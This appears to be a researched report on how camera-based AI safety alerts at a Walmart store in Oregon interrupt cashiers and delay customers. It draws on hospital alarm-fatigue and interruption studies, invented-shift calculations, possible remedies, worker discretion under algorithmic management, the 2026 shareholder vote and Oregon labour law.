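Training helps workers respond to alarms somewhat better, but it doesn't make the alarms more accurate. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after the nurses received a manual. They still silenced, ignored or responded late to more than half of the alarms.

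### How far the hospital findings apply to a shop

The most obvious difference between the cashier and the nurses is the number of alarms. The Oregon cashier reported at most 15 alerts in a shift. In Bonafide's first study, even the less exposed nurses could have had 29 unnecessary alarms in two hours. Adult intensive care units average about 820 alarms per patient per day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. No one can use a finding about nurses who hear an alarm every minute or two to predict how a cashier will react to one every half hour.

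However, a store alert may take longer to check than a hospital alert. A nurse can sometimes tell from the doorway that a child has just pulled off a sensor, but a cashier may have to cross the store to look at the floor. A few wasted trips might be enough to make her doubt the next alert.

She would also learn quickly how reliable the alerts were, because a dry floor is easy to recognise. A nurse may need to examine a patient to be sure that an alarm was false. If a cashier answered 15 alerts in a shift at 27% precision, she would find nothing about 11 times. She would then have good reason to expect the next alert to be false too.

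The cashier might find it harder than the San Francisco nurses did to tell which alerts are urgent. Their hospital monitors gave three beeps for a crisis, two for a warning and one for an advisory. No public document shows whether the Oregon store's alerts distinguish a chemical spill from a misplaced box. If they all look and sound alike, she can't answer the serious ones in about a minute and leave the rest, as the nurses did.

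Ignoring a store alert is also usually less dangerous. A patient can die within minutes if staff miss a heart alarm, but most spills are cleaned up before anyone gets hurt. It is therefore more reasonable to let a store alert wait, although a cashier who fears discipline could still answer alerts she believes are false.

Shop workers probably also respond less to alarms that are usually false, since the effect appears in psychology experiments as well as hospitals and doesn't depend on anything specific to nursing. The response times and percentages don't apply to shops, however.

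The cashier did not describe alarm fatigue, at least in what IBTimes UK reported. She complained that the alerts got in the way of helping a customer, which suggests she was still paying attention to them. The August summary of Walmart workers' complaints mentions constant false alerts but doesn't report that anyone had begun to ignore them. The research suggests that alarm fatigue is a risk at her store, but there is no evidence yet that it has happened.

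### When workers trust alerts too much

More reliable alerts bring a different risk. A worker who learns that nearly every alert is real may also assume that the floor is clean when her phone is silent, and stop looking for hazards herself. Researchers call this over-reliance "automation complacency."

High precision does not justify that assumption, because precision does not measure how many hazards the software missed. The model in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* had a precision of 89.5% in its test but missed about 4 thefts in 10. A guard who assumed that no alert meant no theft would have let many thieves leave, even though most of the alerts were correct. The higher threshold in the invented store has the same drawback. It raises precision from 27% to 74%, which gives workers more reason to trust the system, but it also makes the system miss three times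 as many hazardous checks.

Bråberg and colleagues describe a case in which hospital staff turned off a patient's alarms after surgery and did not turn them back on. Nobody noticed that the patient was struggling to breathe, and the patient died. A store camera can stop sending alerts for more ordinary reasons, such as a dirty lens or a new display that blocks its view.

The best protection is for employees to keep checking the floor, and a store can also use their patrols to test the software. If workers reported which alerts were false, managers could calculate what share of alerts were correct. But the alert log contains only scenes the software flagged, so to estimate what share of hazards the software detects, managers would also need to know about hazards that employees or customers found when no alert had gone out.

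## How interruptions delay customers and what reduces them

Even an alert about a real hazard can come at a bad moment for a customer. The worker has to leave, and when she comes back she needs time to remember where she was. She may also resume in the wrong place and skip or repeat a step. Psychologists have measured these delays and mistakes, mostly in students working at computers, and hospital researchers have studied them in nurses. Neither group does a cashier's job, so the studies are more useful for understanding how interruptions cause problems than for estimating how large those problems are in a shop.

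### Mistakes after a few seconds

Dismissing an alert with a tap might take three seconds. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested interruptions about that short on 300 students at Michigan State University. The students repeated a cycle of seven steps in the order of the letters in the word UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about characters on a screen. At U, for example, they pressed one key if a character was underlined and another if it was in italics. At R, they chose between red and yellow. Any screen could be used for any step, so the students had to remember which step came next.

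About once every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters before going on. This took 200 of the students an average of 4.4 seconds. They did the wrong step 5.8% of the time right after the interruption, compared with 1.8% on later steps. The other 100 students typed only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, and their error rate still rose from 2.0% to 4.3%. In both groups, the effect was gone by the second step after the interruption.

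The interruptions barely slowed the students. After the longer ones, the next step took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73, and after the shorter ones there was no measurable delay. When students picked the right step, they did it as accurately as before. But they had lost their place, and after the longer interruptions they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one.

A cashier who loses her place might scan an item twice or ask a customer something he has already answered. She can check for a double scan because the register lists what she has scanned. Altmann and colleagues note that in earlier experiments people usually restarted more slowly after an interruption but made no extra errors, and that many of those experiments gave people more information on the screen. People who can look back may take longer to restart but resume in the right place. There is no such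 record of a conversation, so the cashier and her customer have to remember what they were talking about.

The longer interruptions added 4 percentage points to the error rate. If a cashier reacted the same way, 15 alerts would cause about 0.6 extra errors in a shift, or three in a five-shift week. That estimate is probably too high for familiar work, because the researchers designed their task to produce errors and told students who scored above 90% to go faster. People rarely make mistakes in everyday routines, so an earlier team had volunteers make 50 cups of coffee each to get enough errors to analyse.

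### Longer interruptions and better moments

If the cashier has to go look at a floor, she will be away for minutes rather than seconds. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports an experiment in which 65 people did the wrong step 22.3% of the time after long interruptions and 6.8% of the time after short ones.

A common explanation is that the memory of the last completed step fades during the interruption, until it is hardly stronger than the memory of earlier steps. According to this theory, the memory fades fastest at the start, so a three-minute absence may not cause many more errors than a two-minute one, although the customer still waits another minute.

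The timing of an interruption also matters. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025), 48 psychology students made a series of six quick decisions about numbers, split into two groups of three, such as whether a digit was odd or even. Sometimes a letter appeared before the second, third or fourth decision, and they had to classify letters as vowels or consonants for two or four seconds before they could continue.

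The experiment only partly supports waiting for a natural break. The researchers expected the break between the two groups, just before the fourth decision, to be the best moment to interrupt. Interruptions there caused less trouble than interruptions before the third decision, but so did interruptions before the second, which, like the third, fell inside a group. Hirsch and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers watched videos of a task and marked its natural breaks. Interrupting other people at the moments predicted to be best made them less annoyed and frustrated but did not help them restart.

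For a cashier, the obvious break is between customers. If an alert were held until then, she would have no unfinished transaction to resume.

People may also get used to interruptions. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* compared groups that received between 24 and 214 interruptions. All the groups made more errors on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, but those interrupted more often made fewer errors per interrupted task. So a cashier who gets alerts every day might handle each one better than a newcomer. But practice would not shorten the walk to the spill, so the customer would still have to wait.

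Interruptions harm some kinds of work more than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions lowered the quality of people's work as well as taking up time. But in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, interruptions had no overall effect on the quality of people's choices. Participants seem to have remembered some of what they had learned before the interruption and used it afterwards. A cashier may therefore recover easily if she is interrupted while helping someone choose between two products, but an interruption while she is counting out change is riskier because she has to remember how far she had got.

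### Interrupted nurses

Nurses are a closer comparison to cashiers than students at a keyboard are, since they do practical work around people who want something from them. *Work Interruption Experienced by Nurses during Medication Administration Process and Associated Factors* cites earlier studies that counted 5.5 to 14 interruptions an hour. The Oregon cashier's maximum of 15 alerts would come to only about two an hour over an eight-hour shift, though customers and colleagues presumably interrupt her too.

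*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where researchers interrupted nurses who were preparing and giving drugs. Significantly more nurses made mistakes when interrupted than when not. Of 18 interrupted nurses, 16 made an error checking the volume of a drug in a syringe, and 17 made one checking the volume programmed into a pump.

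The researchers then developed safeguards for these tasks and tested them while the interruptions continued. Error rates on the two tasks fell from 89% and 94% to 58%, with 11 of 19 nurses still making an error on each. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an employer can reduce the harm from interruptions it cannot prevent. A store could do something similar with a register that keeps the sale open and shows the last item scanned, though this would help only with errors and would not shorten the customer's wait.

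### A shift with 15 alerts

Suppose the cashier works for eight hours and gets 15 alerts, the most she reported. If she can deal with each alert in ten seconds without leaving the register, they take two and a half minutes of her shift. If each takes three minutes because she has to walk over and look, they take 45 minutes, or about 9% of the shift. The shift length and the time per alert are assumptions.

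Now suppose that a customer needs four minutes of her time and that alerts arrive at random. Four minutes is 1/120 of the shift, so each alert has a 119/120 chance of missing the conversation. The chance that all 15 miss it is:

(119/120)^15 ≈ 0.88

That leaves a chance of about 12% that at least one alert arrives during the conversation.

The customer might also arrive while the cashier is away dealing with an earlier alert. An alert that came up to three minutes before the customer would still be keeping the cashier busy, so the period in which an alert would delay the customer grows from four minutes to seven, and the chance of a delay rises to about 20%. IBTimes UK's account of the crying customer fits either order of events.

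An alert is unlikely to delay any one customer, but if the cashier has eight of these conversations in a shift, an alert will interrupt at least one of them on nearly two out of three shifts. She could therefore fairly say that alerts keep interrupting her with customers, even if her manager could fairly reply that most customers never notice.

If she usually gets five alerts rather than 15, the chance of an interruption during a four-minute conversation is about 4%. The chance would be higher in busy hours if more shoppers cause more spills.

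### When nobody else is free

A cashier who has idle time between customers can catch up quickly after an alert. Suppose hers is the only lane, a customer arrives every three minutes, and each takes two minutes to serve. If she leaves for three minutes just as a customer arrives, that customer waits three minutes, the next waits two, and the third waits one. The fourth arrives nine minutes after she left and doesn't have to wait.

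If each customer takes 2 minutes and 42 seconds, she is busy 90% of the time and catches up much more slowly. The same three-minute absence delays ten customers by a total of 16.5 minutes, and the line takes 30 minutes to clear. With an alert every 32 minutes, the next one would come about two minutes after the line cleared.

In this example, the time needed to clear the line is the length of her absence divided by the share of her time that is free:

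- with a third of her time free, 3 ÷ 1/3 = 9 minutes
- with a tenth of her time free, 3 ÷ 1/10 = 30 minutes

Real customers don't arrive at exact intervals, so real lines would be less regular, but a busier cashier would still take longer to recover. Opening a second register or sending someone else to look at the floor would shorten the line.

That person has to be free, though. If each of her colleagues is busy 80% of the time, nobody will be free for 80% of alerts when one colleague is on the alert list, about 51% when three are, and about 33% when five are. These figures assume that colleagues are busy independently of one another. In a rush they are all busy at once, so adding names to the list helps much less.

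Angela Garner, a former worker at the supermarket chain Fred Meyer, described this kind of situation to Oregon legislators in 2013. Her store had two sets of four self-checkout registers. She said one cashier often looked after all eight because the other was on a break or the store had not scheduled a second person. On one busy day, one of her four registers was broken and a colleague was in charge of the other set. A customer who wanted cigarettes had to wait because the colleague's registers were full as well. Garner was not a neutral witness, since she had lost her job after what happened that day and was supporting a bill to ban alcohol and tobacco sales at self-checkouts. Her account is also old and concerns another company. It does show that a store can have few staff to spare when a task takes someone away for three minutes.

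A store that expects cashiers to answer alerts could include the time this takes in its staffing plans. In the invented shift, a cashier who is busy with customers 90% of the time has 48 free minutes, and answering alerts takes 45 of them. That leaves her three minutes for everything else, including a customer who needs more help than usual.

### Why a short wait can matter more to a distressed customer

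The available evidence does not show whether the pregnancy test was in a locked case. Even if it was on an open shelf, a wait of a few minutes could have been harder on this customer than on most.

Stores can measure how long people queue, but an average would almost completely hide one customer's delay. If one customer in 200 waits an extra three minutes, the average wait rises by less than a second. A customer who gives up and leaves may not be counted at all, because waits measured at the register include only the people who reach it.

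Most shoppers who wait three minutes are only bored or late, but a shopper who is crying spends that time in front of strangers. She may not want anyone else to know what she is buying, and she may have found it hard to ask even once. If the cashier leaves halfway through, the customer has to wait for the cashier to return or explain herself to another employee. Going home without the test may seem easier. This is inference, because the customer has not publicly said what she wanted or how the delay affected her.

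It suggests that when two workers are available, the second should usually take the alert while the first stays with the customer. Handing over the customer could expose private details to another employee and require the problem to be explained again, but the second worker can respond to a hazard once they know where it is.

The cashier could give quick help, such as naming an aisle, before looking at her phone, as long as the alert allowed ten seconds for an answer.

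### Ways to interrupt less

The table shows five remedies applied to the invented shift of 15 alerts at three minutes each. In the first, the cashier handles 12 alerts between customers, on the assumption that only the other three are urgent. With sharing, she and two colleagues take five alerts each. Grouping combines nine minor notices into three rounds of five minutes. In the last row, the store removes ten of the 15 alerts, which are assumed to be useless.

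| Remedy | Interruptions at any moment | Minutes spent on alerts | Chance of one during a 4-minute conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 45 | about 12% |
| Ranking by urgency | 3 | 45 | about 2% |
| Sharing with two colleagues | 5 | 15 | about 4% |
| Defer button | 15 | 45 | about 12%, but she can finish first |
| Grouping minor notices | 9 | 33 | about 7% |
| Removing useless alerts | 5 | 15 | about 4% |

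A system that ranked alerts by urgency would interrupt the cashier for broken glass but hold an alert about a misplaced basket until she was free. Hospital nurses already rank alarms themselves when they can tell which ones are life-threatening.

Ranking alerts doesn't reduce the cashier's work, since the cashier still answers all 15. It also depends on software that may misclassify a hazard. If the software labels cooking oil as water, the spill would get too low a rank, and the cashier would have no reason to hurry. Minor hazards can also get worse, as when shoppers push carts through a small puddle and spread it down the aisle. A store could limit this risk by raising an alert's rank the longer it stays open.

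The ranking would also have to account for what the worker is doing. A damp patch may justify leaving a register with no customers, but not walking away from a customer who is crying. Software that ranks hazards only against each other can't weigh them against the worker's current task.

Sending the alert to a free worker is the only remedy in the table that can deal with a real hazard at once while the cashier stays with her customer. It works best for spills, which any worker can clean up. It is less useful for the self-checkout alerts that HuffPost described, because the customer needs help at the machine and the host is usually the nearest employee.

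The system needs a way to identify who is free, and open sales alone are not enough. Workers could set their own status, but they would often forget to update it. If the system alerts someone who is busy, the hazard remains while the alert passes to the next person. Alerting everyone at once avoids this delay but interrupts the whole team.

Sharing also leaves the total amount of work unchanged. In the table, the cashier saves 30 minutes because her two colleagues spend 15 minutes each. If they have customers of their own, those customers are delayed instead, in another part of the store.

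A "busy" or defer button would let the cashier finish with her customer before dealing with an alert. The delay to alerts would be small. Eight four-minute conversations take up 32 minutes of the shift, so on average only one of the 15 alerts would arrive during one of them. Putting it off until the conversation ended would delay it by two minutes on average and four at most.

Two minutes is a long time to leave a chemical spill, so the button could be limited to less serious hazards, such as a fallen price tag, or it could pass the serious ones to a colleague. The alert should also come back by itself when the time is up, because a worker who has to remember it may forget, or the effort could distract her from the customer.

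Pressing the button would still interrupt her briefly. Altmann and colleagues found that less than three seconds of typing was enough to make people lose their place. Setting a status before the conversation would avoid this, but she can't always predict when a customer will need her.

Hospitals have tried a simpler "busy" signal. In *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, some nurses wore vests that asked people not to interrupt them while they gave out medicines. Researchers watched them and counted the doses during which somebody interrupted:

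| Group | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses with vests | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Nurses without vests | 23.8% | 20.8% |

Nurses were interrupted slightly more often after they started wearing the vests. They had fewer interruptions than the other nurses during the trial, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they had also had fewer before it. The vests did not noticeably reduce mistakes either. Nurses who wore them made at least one error in 7.1% of observed doses, compared with 6.2% for the others.

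Most of the interruptions came from sources such as patients' relatives, other patients, phones, noise and missing supplies. A vest doesn't stop phones from ringing or supplies from running out, and a worried relative may ignore it. A defer button only has to hold back messages from software that the store controls, which is easier. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the button, but better evidence against relying on a badge or sign to protect a cashier from interruptions by people.

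A children's ward in Turkey had better results with a wider set of changes, according to *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors*. Nurses wore armbands while preparing and giving medicines, and the ward put warnings on the door of the preparation room. It also arranged earlier deliveries from the pharmacy, introduced guidelines and raised the number of nurses per patient. Errors fell from 28.2% of 1,686 observed doses to 21.4% of 1,460. The ward made all the changes together and the study had no comparison ward, so nobody can tell how much the armbands contributed. The researchers identified workload as the leading cause of errors, so the extra nurses plausibly explain part of the drop.

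The store could collect minor notices, such as those about stray baskets and fallen tags, and send them together, preferably when the cashier comes back from a break or closes her register. She would be interrupted less often and could deal with several notices in one walk around the store.

But a five-minute round takes longer than a single check, so a customer who is waiting when it starts is worse off than before. The experiments with short and long interruptions also suggest that the cashier would be more likely to lose her place. Grouping therefore makes most sense when the rounds happen between customers. The table assumes that rounds can start at any time, which lowers the chance of an interruption only to 7%. If the store held the rounds until she was free, only the six ungrouped alerts could interrupt a conversation, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

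Some notices will be out of date when they arrive because a colleague has already picked up the basket. This saves work if the system detects it, but otherwise the cashier walks over for nothing. A more serious risk is that the software classifies a real danger as minor and holds the alert until the next round.

**Removing useless alerts.** The store can remove false alerts by improving the software, and it can stop sending correct ones that call for no action. In the previous section's invented store, the better software could report the same real hazards with about five alerts instead of 15, which would save the cashier 30 minutes of her shift without her ignoring any alerts.

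Raising the threshold costs less than improving the software, but it causes more missed hazards. Adding a short delay before each alert is also inexpensive, but someone could slip on a spill during the delay.

Before removing a type of alert for good, a store could record it for a few weeks without notifying anyone. Managers could then compare the record with the hazards that employees found on their own. If none of the recorded alerts matched a real problem, the store would lose little by removing that type. If some did, it could send that type to the cleaning staff instead of the front end.

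If the Oregon store responded to complaints about false alerts by switching off all notices to its workers' phones, it could also lose colleagues' calls for help. The cashier in United for Respect's account said her store no longer had that kind of alert.

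## Who decides whether an alert can wait at Walmart

A defer button would help the Oregon cashier only if she felt free to press it. Walmart can tell workers they may overrule the software and still leave them little choice in practice. How much choice they have depends on what the screen lets them do, what the system records, what managers see, and what workers expect to happen if a task stays open.

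Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or judge work. An alert that sends a cashier to check a floor assigns her work. If the system also records how long she took, her manager can use the same alert to judge her.

### Permission and practical freedom

A store might have a written rule that cashiers may finish with a customer before answering an alert. But if the phone keeps buzzing and offers only a "done" button, a cashier who finishes with her customer first has to put up with the noise or falsely report that she checked the floor. A "with a customer" button would let her wait without making a false report.

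A log might show that an alert arrived at 2:00 and that the cashier closed it at 2:09. Unless the log also includes a reason, a manager who reads it the next day can't tell whether she was helping someone in tears or ignoring her phone. A manager who sees only a weekly score for each worker knows even less.

A response-time target can make permission to let an alert wait useless. Suppose managers expect workers to answer 95% of alerts within five minutes. A cashier who gets 15 alerts in a shift and lets one wait answers 93% on time and misses the target. If managers measured the same target over a five-shift week of 75 alerts, she could let three wait and still reach 96%. These figures are invented, and no public source shows whether Walmart sets a target for answering safety alerts.

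A cashier with a customer in front of her has no time to look up the policy. She will probably go by what happened the last time she or a colleague left an alert open. If a supervisor complained, she is likely to answer the next one at once, whatever head office has said. If the supervisor instead offered to check the floor for her, she has learned that she can ask for that help.

### The no-penalty assurance

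The only sign that Walmart has given workers permission to wait is the August summary by Daily News, which reports that the vice president promised not to penalise employees for bypassing AI instructions. Without the original report, the vice president's exact words and the question that prompted them are unknown.

Even if the summary is accurate, a lot depends on what Walmart counts as a penalty. The company uses an algorithm to set hourly employees' raises based on performance, according to a shareholder proposal described in PYMNTS's *Walmart Shareholders Reject Bid to Require AI Workplace Impact Report* (2026). If that system took account of unanswered alerts, a worker could get a smaller raise without being disciplined. Nothing published suggests that it does, but an assurance about discipline alone would not rule it out.

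It is also unclear whether a safety alert counts as an "AI instruction". Stores expect workers to deal with spills whether or not software finds them. If a cashier left a real spill on the floor, her manager could blame her for ignoring a hazard and say the AI had nothing to do with it. The assurance would protect her best when the alert was false, but she often can't tell whether an alert is false until she goes to look.

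The summary says that despite the assurance, workers face pressure from systems that "default to expecting perfect performance". It gives no example of Walmart penalising a worker, so it doesn't show that the company broke its word. The assurance and the claim about pressure can both be true, because a worker can feel pressure from a timer or a score without receiving a warning.

### Smart Path and the cost of overruling software

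The clearest example in the August summary involves Smart Path, a tool that generates routes for collecting the goods in an order. Workers reported that the routes were unrealistic. The tool also directed drivers to pick up frozen items first, and the items melted.

The name Smart Path hasn't been found in any other source so far, and the summary doesn't show how often this happened. But Walmart does use software for this kind of work. Business Insider's *Walmart’s AI Is Changing What People See* (2026) reports that Walmart's order pickers, who collect goods for online orders, follow an AI-generated route through the store.

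The food may have melted because the software tries to shorten the walk. If the freezers are closest to where the trip starts, the shortest route may begin there, unless someone has programmed the tool to leave frozen goods until last. This is a guess, but a worker wouldn't need to know the cause to see that ice cream should come last.

Acting on that knowledge may take her longer. Say the suggested route takes 30 minutes and saving the frozen food for last adds three. The ice cream spends a few minutes in the cart instead of nearly half an hour, but the worker is 10% slower than the software's estimate. If her manager sees only the time, she looks worse even though she made the better decision. Permission to change the route would help more if the store also adjusted the expected time, or at least let her record why she took longer.

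Other people may also depend on the route. Greg Cathey, Walmart's head of digital fulfilment, told reporters that AI determines when, during a picker's route, staff at an in-store Subway restaurant should start making a sandwich for the same order. A picker who changes her route could arrive after the sandwich has gone cold. As Walmart coordinates the timing of more tasks, a sensible change by one worker can cause problems for others that she may not be able to see.

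The cashier has a harder decision than the picker, who can see "ice cream" on her list and knows it will melt if she leaves it. A cashier who gets an alert about a wet floor on the other side of the store doesn't know whether there is a puddle, or whether a shopper is about to step in it. So she is more likely to need a manager or colleague to share the decision.

The assurance may not cover some of the workers in the Smart Path complaint. The summary mentions delivery drivers as well as retail employees, but the reported promise is to employees. A driver who works as a contractor would need a separate promise that bypassing a route won't affect the work Walmart offers.

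### The June 2026 shareholder meeting

Workers had complained publicly about AI and time pressure two months before the August summary. At Walmart's annual meeting on 4 June 2026, United for Respect, the workers' group that published Mriana's account, asked shareholders to back a report on AI and automation. The report would have set out Walmart's principles for addressing and measuring their effects on its workforce.

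Ava Williams, an overnight stocker at a Walmart in Spokane, Washington, presented the proposal. Brown and Tabassum, reporting for Reuters, wrote that she had "repeatedly tried to sound the alarm" about AI-driven standards, which she said were leading to injuries, burnout and high turnover. "We're expected to meet impossible timelines," she told the meeting. She said workers were sometimes pressured to skip sanitising shelves and checking for expired products, and that there was "zero accountability for the tools that now impact our safety".

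Williams did not ask Walmart to give up the technology. According to Business Insider, she wanted "technology that works for us, not against us".

Her account suggests a limit to the no-penalty assurance. A worker who skips the check for expired food is trying to keep up with the software, not bypass it. A promise not to punish workers for ignoring an instruction gives them no extra time, so those with too much to do still have to skip something, probably something nobody measures. If the Oregon store times responses to alerts but not conversations with customers, the cashier has a reason to cut the conversations short.

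Williams stocks shelves at night, and she doesn't mention safety alerts in either report. She was also arguing for a proposal, and she spoke before the vice president's assurance appeared in the August summary. If the vice president gave that assurance after June, Williams's complaint can't be used to judge how well it has worked.

United for Respect Education Fund, an organisation related to United for Respect, had tried to show that such concerns were common. Its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2026), which urged shareholders to vote for the proposal, reported a national survey of Walmart associates from November 2025 to April 2026. Nearly 70% said they did not trust Walmart to put workers' well-being first as it introduced AI, and 65% counted automated management among their top fears.

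The most relevant result for the cashier is that 58% reported less access to a human manager when problems arose, or less contact with human coworkers. A cashier who can't quickly reach a supervisor to ask whether an alert can wait has to decide alone and may have to justify the decision later. One associate in Texas said the company's automated human resources system "does everything to keep you from an actual person".

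The group does not say how many people took the survey or how it found them. Workers who already distrusted Walmart may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages can't be assumed to represent all associates. The survey also combined managers and coworkers in one figure, so the number of workers who had trouble reaching a manager is unknown.

The board recommended voting against all four shareholder proposals that year, including this one. According to the Education Fund's notice, the board argued that Walmart already disclosed enough for shareholders to judge how AI was affecting the workforce. It cited "active Board and Board committee oversight" and the appointment of technology executives to important committees.

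The United for Respect Education Fund replied that Walmart had described who was responsible but not what they measured. Among other things, it wanted a comparison of highly automated sites with others on injury rates, productivity targets and staff turnover. Those figures could help show whether Williams was right about timelines and injuries. But the group's list did not include the accuracy of safety alerts or workers' freedom to delay them, so even a full report might not have settled the Oregon cashier's complaint.

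Shareholders rejected the proposal by a wide margin. The table gives the final count from Walmart's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and the vote on a separate proposal for a report on workplace health and safety governance.

| Proposed report | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce impact of AI and automation | 323,453,709 | 6,138,362,361 | 68,759,366 | 4.95% |
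| Workplace health and safety governance | 433,230,655 | 6,013,774,452 | 83,570,329 | 6.63% |

Walmart's *2026 proxy statement*, which explains the votes to shareholders, says an abstention has the effect of a vote against. Excluding abstentions would raise support for the AI report only to 5.0%.

Each share carries one vote, so the result reflects the views of the largest shareholders. Investors overwhelmingly declined to ask for the report. They may have trusted the board, thought the report would cost too much, or followed the board's recommendation without looking closely. The vote doesn't show whether workers have enough time to do their jobs.

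### Walmart's case for its technology

Walmart says its people will remain in charge. Burleigh quoted its chief people officer, Donna Morris, telling employees in June 2026: "Technology will power our future. But our associates will lead it." Josh Allen, the company's head of frontline training, told reporters the same week that Walmart's approach to AI emphasised "responsible use and human judgment". He said learning to use AI "should build confidence, not pressure".

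These statements support the cashier's freedom to use her judgment, but they are general. Allen was talking about training, and Morris was addressing fears about jobs. Neither said what an associate should do when an alert arrives while she is helping a customer.

In February 2026 Walmart announced free AI training for 1.6 million employees in the United States and Canada, including an eight-hour Google course on the basics. Morris has said it is "unfortunate" when businesses use AI to cut workers instead of training them. The United for Respect Education Fund said it had not met any associate who had been invited to a separate programme with OpenAI or told how to join. Walmart officially launched that programme in June, after the group had finished its survey, so access may have improved since.

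Training could help a cashier understand why a camera mistakes glare for water. It would not let her silence the alert.

Walmart also offers workers some influence over the software. At the June meetings, executives promoted Code Puppy, an AI tool that lets employees, including hourly forklift drivers, build their own programs. Chief executive John Furner said the company should take the best idea and spread it, wherever it came from. An associate might therefore be able to propose a better way of handling alerts. That could improve later shifts, but she would still have to use the existing system during this one.

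Walmart told Business Insider that employees have multiple channels for sharing ideas and concerns. Some evidence suggests that the company changes its rules when safety is at stake. SarkariForms' *Walmart changes cart rules for workers filling pick-up orders after safety concerns* reports that Walmart partly reversed recent instructions on loading and moving carts for online orders. The new rules put the safety of customers and workers ahead of order volume.

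A rule like that supports a worker better than a general promise about judgment, because she can cite it if a manager asks why she moved fewer orders. Walmart has not published an equivalent rule for safety alerts, such as one that lets a cashier finish helping a distressed customer unless the alert reports an immediate danger.

### Whether the technology saves time

The strongest argument for the alerts would be that they save workers more time than they take. Walmart claims that AI makes store work more efficient. In its June 2025 announcement of new tools, it also argued that AI reaches its full potential "only when paired with the strengths of our people". None of the tools Walmart has described publicly sends hazard alerts to cashiers, so any time those tools save is weak evidence that the Oregon alerts save time.

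The financial evidence comes mostly from deliveries and warehouses. Brown and Tabassum reported that Walmart's shipping costs had been falling in the 30% range for several quarters, and its finance chief, John David Rainey, has credited investments in AI and automation with helping to reduce them. More than 60% of stores receive goods from automated distribution centres. Lower delivery costs don't give a cashier more time at the register unless the company spends some of the savings there.

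*AI is ‘reshaping’ Walmart and Sparky is leading the charge* (Silberstein, 2026) reports that Walmart's US chief executive, David Guggina, has said AI is helping the company save money, which it reinvests in improving customers' experience. That could mean extra staff at the front end or a better shopping app.

To find out whether safety alerts save time, a store would have to compare the time workers spend answering them with the time they no longer spend looking for hazards. In the invented shift from the previous section, a cashier spends 45 minutes on 15 alerts. The store would save 15 minutes if the cameras replaced 60 minutes of patrols, but lose 25 if they replaced only 20.

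It also matters who gains the time. Cameras could save a floor worker an hour of patrols while adding 45 minutes of work to a cashier's shift. A company total would show 15 minutes saved, but not that the cashier had less time for her customers.

### Reports of falling headcount

An alert can wait more safely if someone else can answer it, so staffing affects how free a cashier is to stay with a customer. Walmart's statements suggest that its overall employment is stable. *Walmart CEO wants ‘everybody to make it to the other side’* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the company's leaders said in September 2025 that they would keep headcount flat for now, even as AI changed every job. In June 2026 Walmart (2026) put its workforce at about 2.1 million worldwide. Reuters put its US workforce at about 1.6 million.

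IBTimes UK, which reported the cashier's complaint, contrasts Walmart's reassurances with "falling headcounts and rushed rollouts" in the headline of *Walmart Tells 2M Workers AI Won't Take Their Jobs* (2026). In the Education Fund's survey, 54% of respondents reported staff reductions at their workplace after AI and automation arrived.

These accounts can be reconciled. A total rounded to 2.1 million could stay the same even if the workforce fell by 50,000. Walmart has more than 10,900 stores, so if all of those jobs were in stores, the average store would lose between four and five people. The total could also stay flat if Walmart cut jobs in some stores and hired in others, or in warehouses. The rounded figure is consistent with a cut of 50,000 jobs, but does not show that Walmart made one.

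Even with flat headcount, workers may have less time than before. Walmart's fast-delivery sales rose more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. If a store fills more online orders with the same staff, and automation doesn't make up the difference, fewer workers may be free to check a floor.

The best-documented recent cuts were at the corporate level, where Walmart cut or moved about 1,000 employees in May 2026 as it combined its technology and product teams, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Tries to Assuage AI Worries as Tech-Related Layoffs Rise* (2026). Retail Gazette's *Walmart tries to persuade staff AI will ‘improve jobs, not replace them’* notes that the company has not linked layoffs in those teams to AI. The corporate cuts would not have left the Oregon store without someone to answer an alert.

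Workers who said in the survey that they had fewer colleagues may be right about the reductions without knowing why they happened. A store can lose staff because sales fall, because managers cut hours, or because people quit and nobody replaces them. The reductions came after new technology, but that doesn't prove the technology caused them.

These figures don't show why one customer had to wait, because whether a colleague is free to help depends on how busy the store is at that moment as well as on how well staffed it is. The Oregon store's schedule for that shift and a record of who received the alert would show whether the cashier had anyone to hand it to. A supervisor who was there could say whether she would have let the alert wait.

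## What law and union agreements say about human oversight

Searches found no Oregon or federal law that gives store workers a general right to delay responding to a software alert. Some laws would protect the cashier in narrower situations, such as a dangerous clean-up or a protest with colleagues. California has gone further on discipline, and some unions have won a say over new technology before employers introduce it, but she works in Oregon and almost certainly has no union contract.

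### Refusing an alert in Oregon

Like most US states, Oregon lets employers dismiss workers for any reason that no specific law forbids. If Walmart tells its cashiers to answer alerts, being busy with a customer does not give a cashier a legal right to refuse. She would have to rely on company policy, such as Walmart's reported promise not to penalise workers who bypass AI instructions.

The main exception is the Oregon Safe Employment Act, which since 2024 has protected workers who refuse, in good faith and with no reasonable alternative, to expose themselves to serious injury or death. That might cover a cashier whose alert sends her to mop up an unknown chemical without gloves, but it wouldn't cover a puddle of juice. It also wouldn't cover staying with a customer in tears, because the danger has to be to the worker.

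The same Act forbids employers from punishing workers for complaining about unsafe conditions. If a worker loses her job within 60 days of such a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. She has a year to take the case to the state's labour bureau.

But the Oregon cashier reportedly complained that a customer had to wait, which is not a hazard to workers. She would have a stronger case if she said that constant false alerts were making her colleagues slow to respond to real spills.

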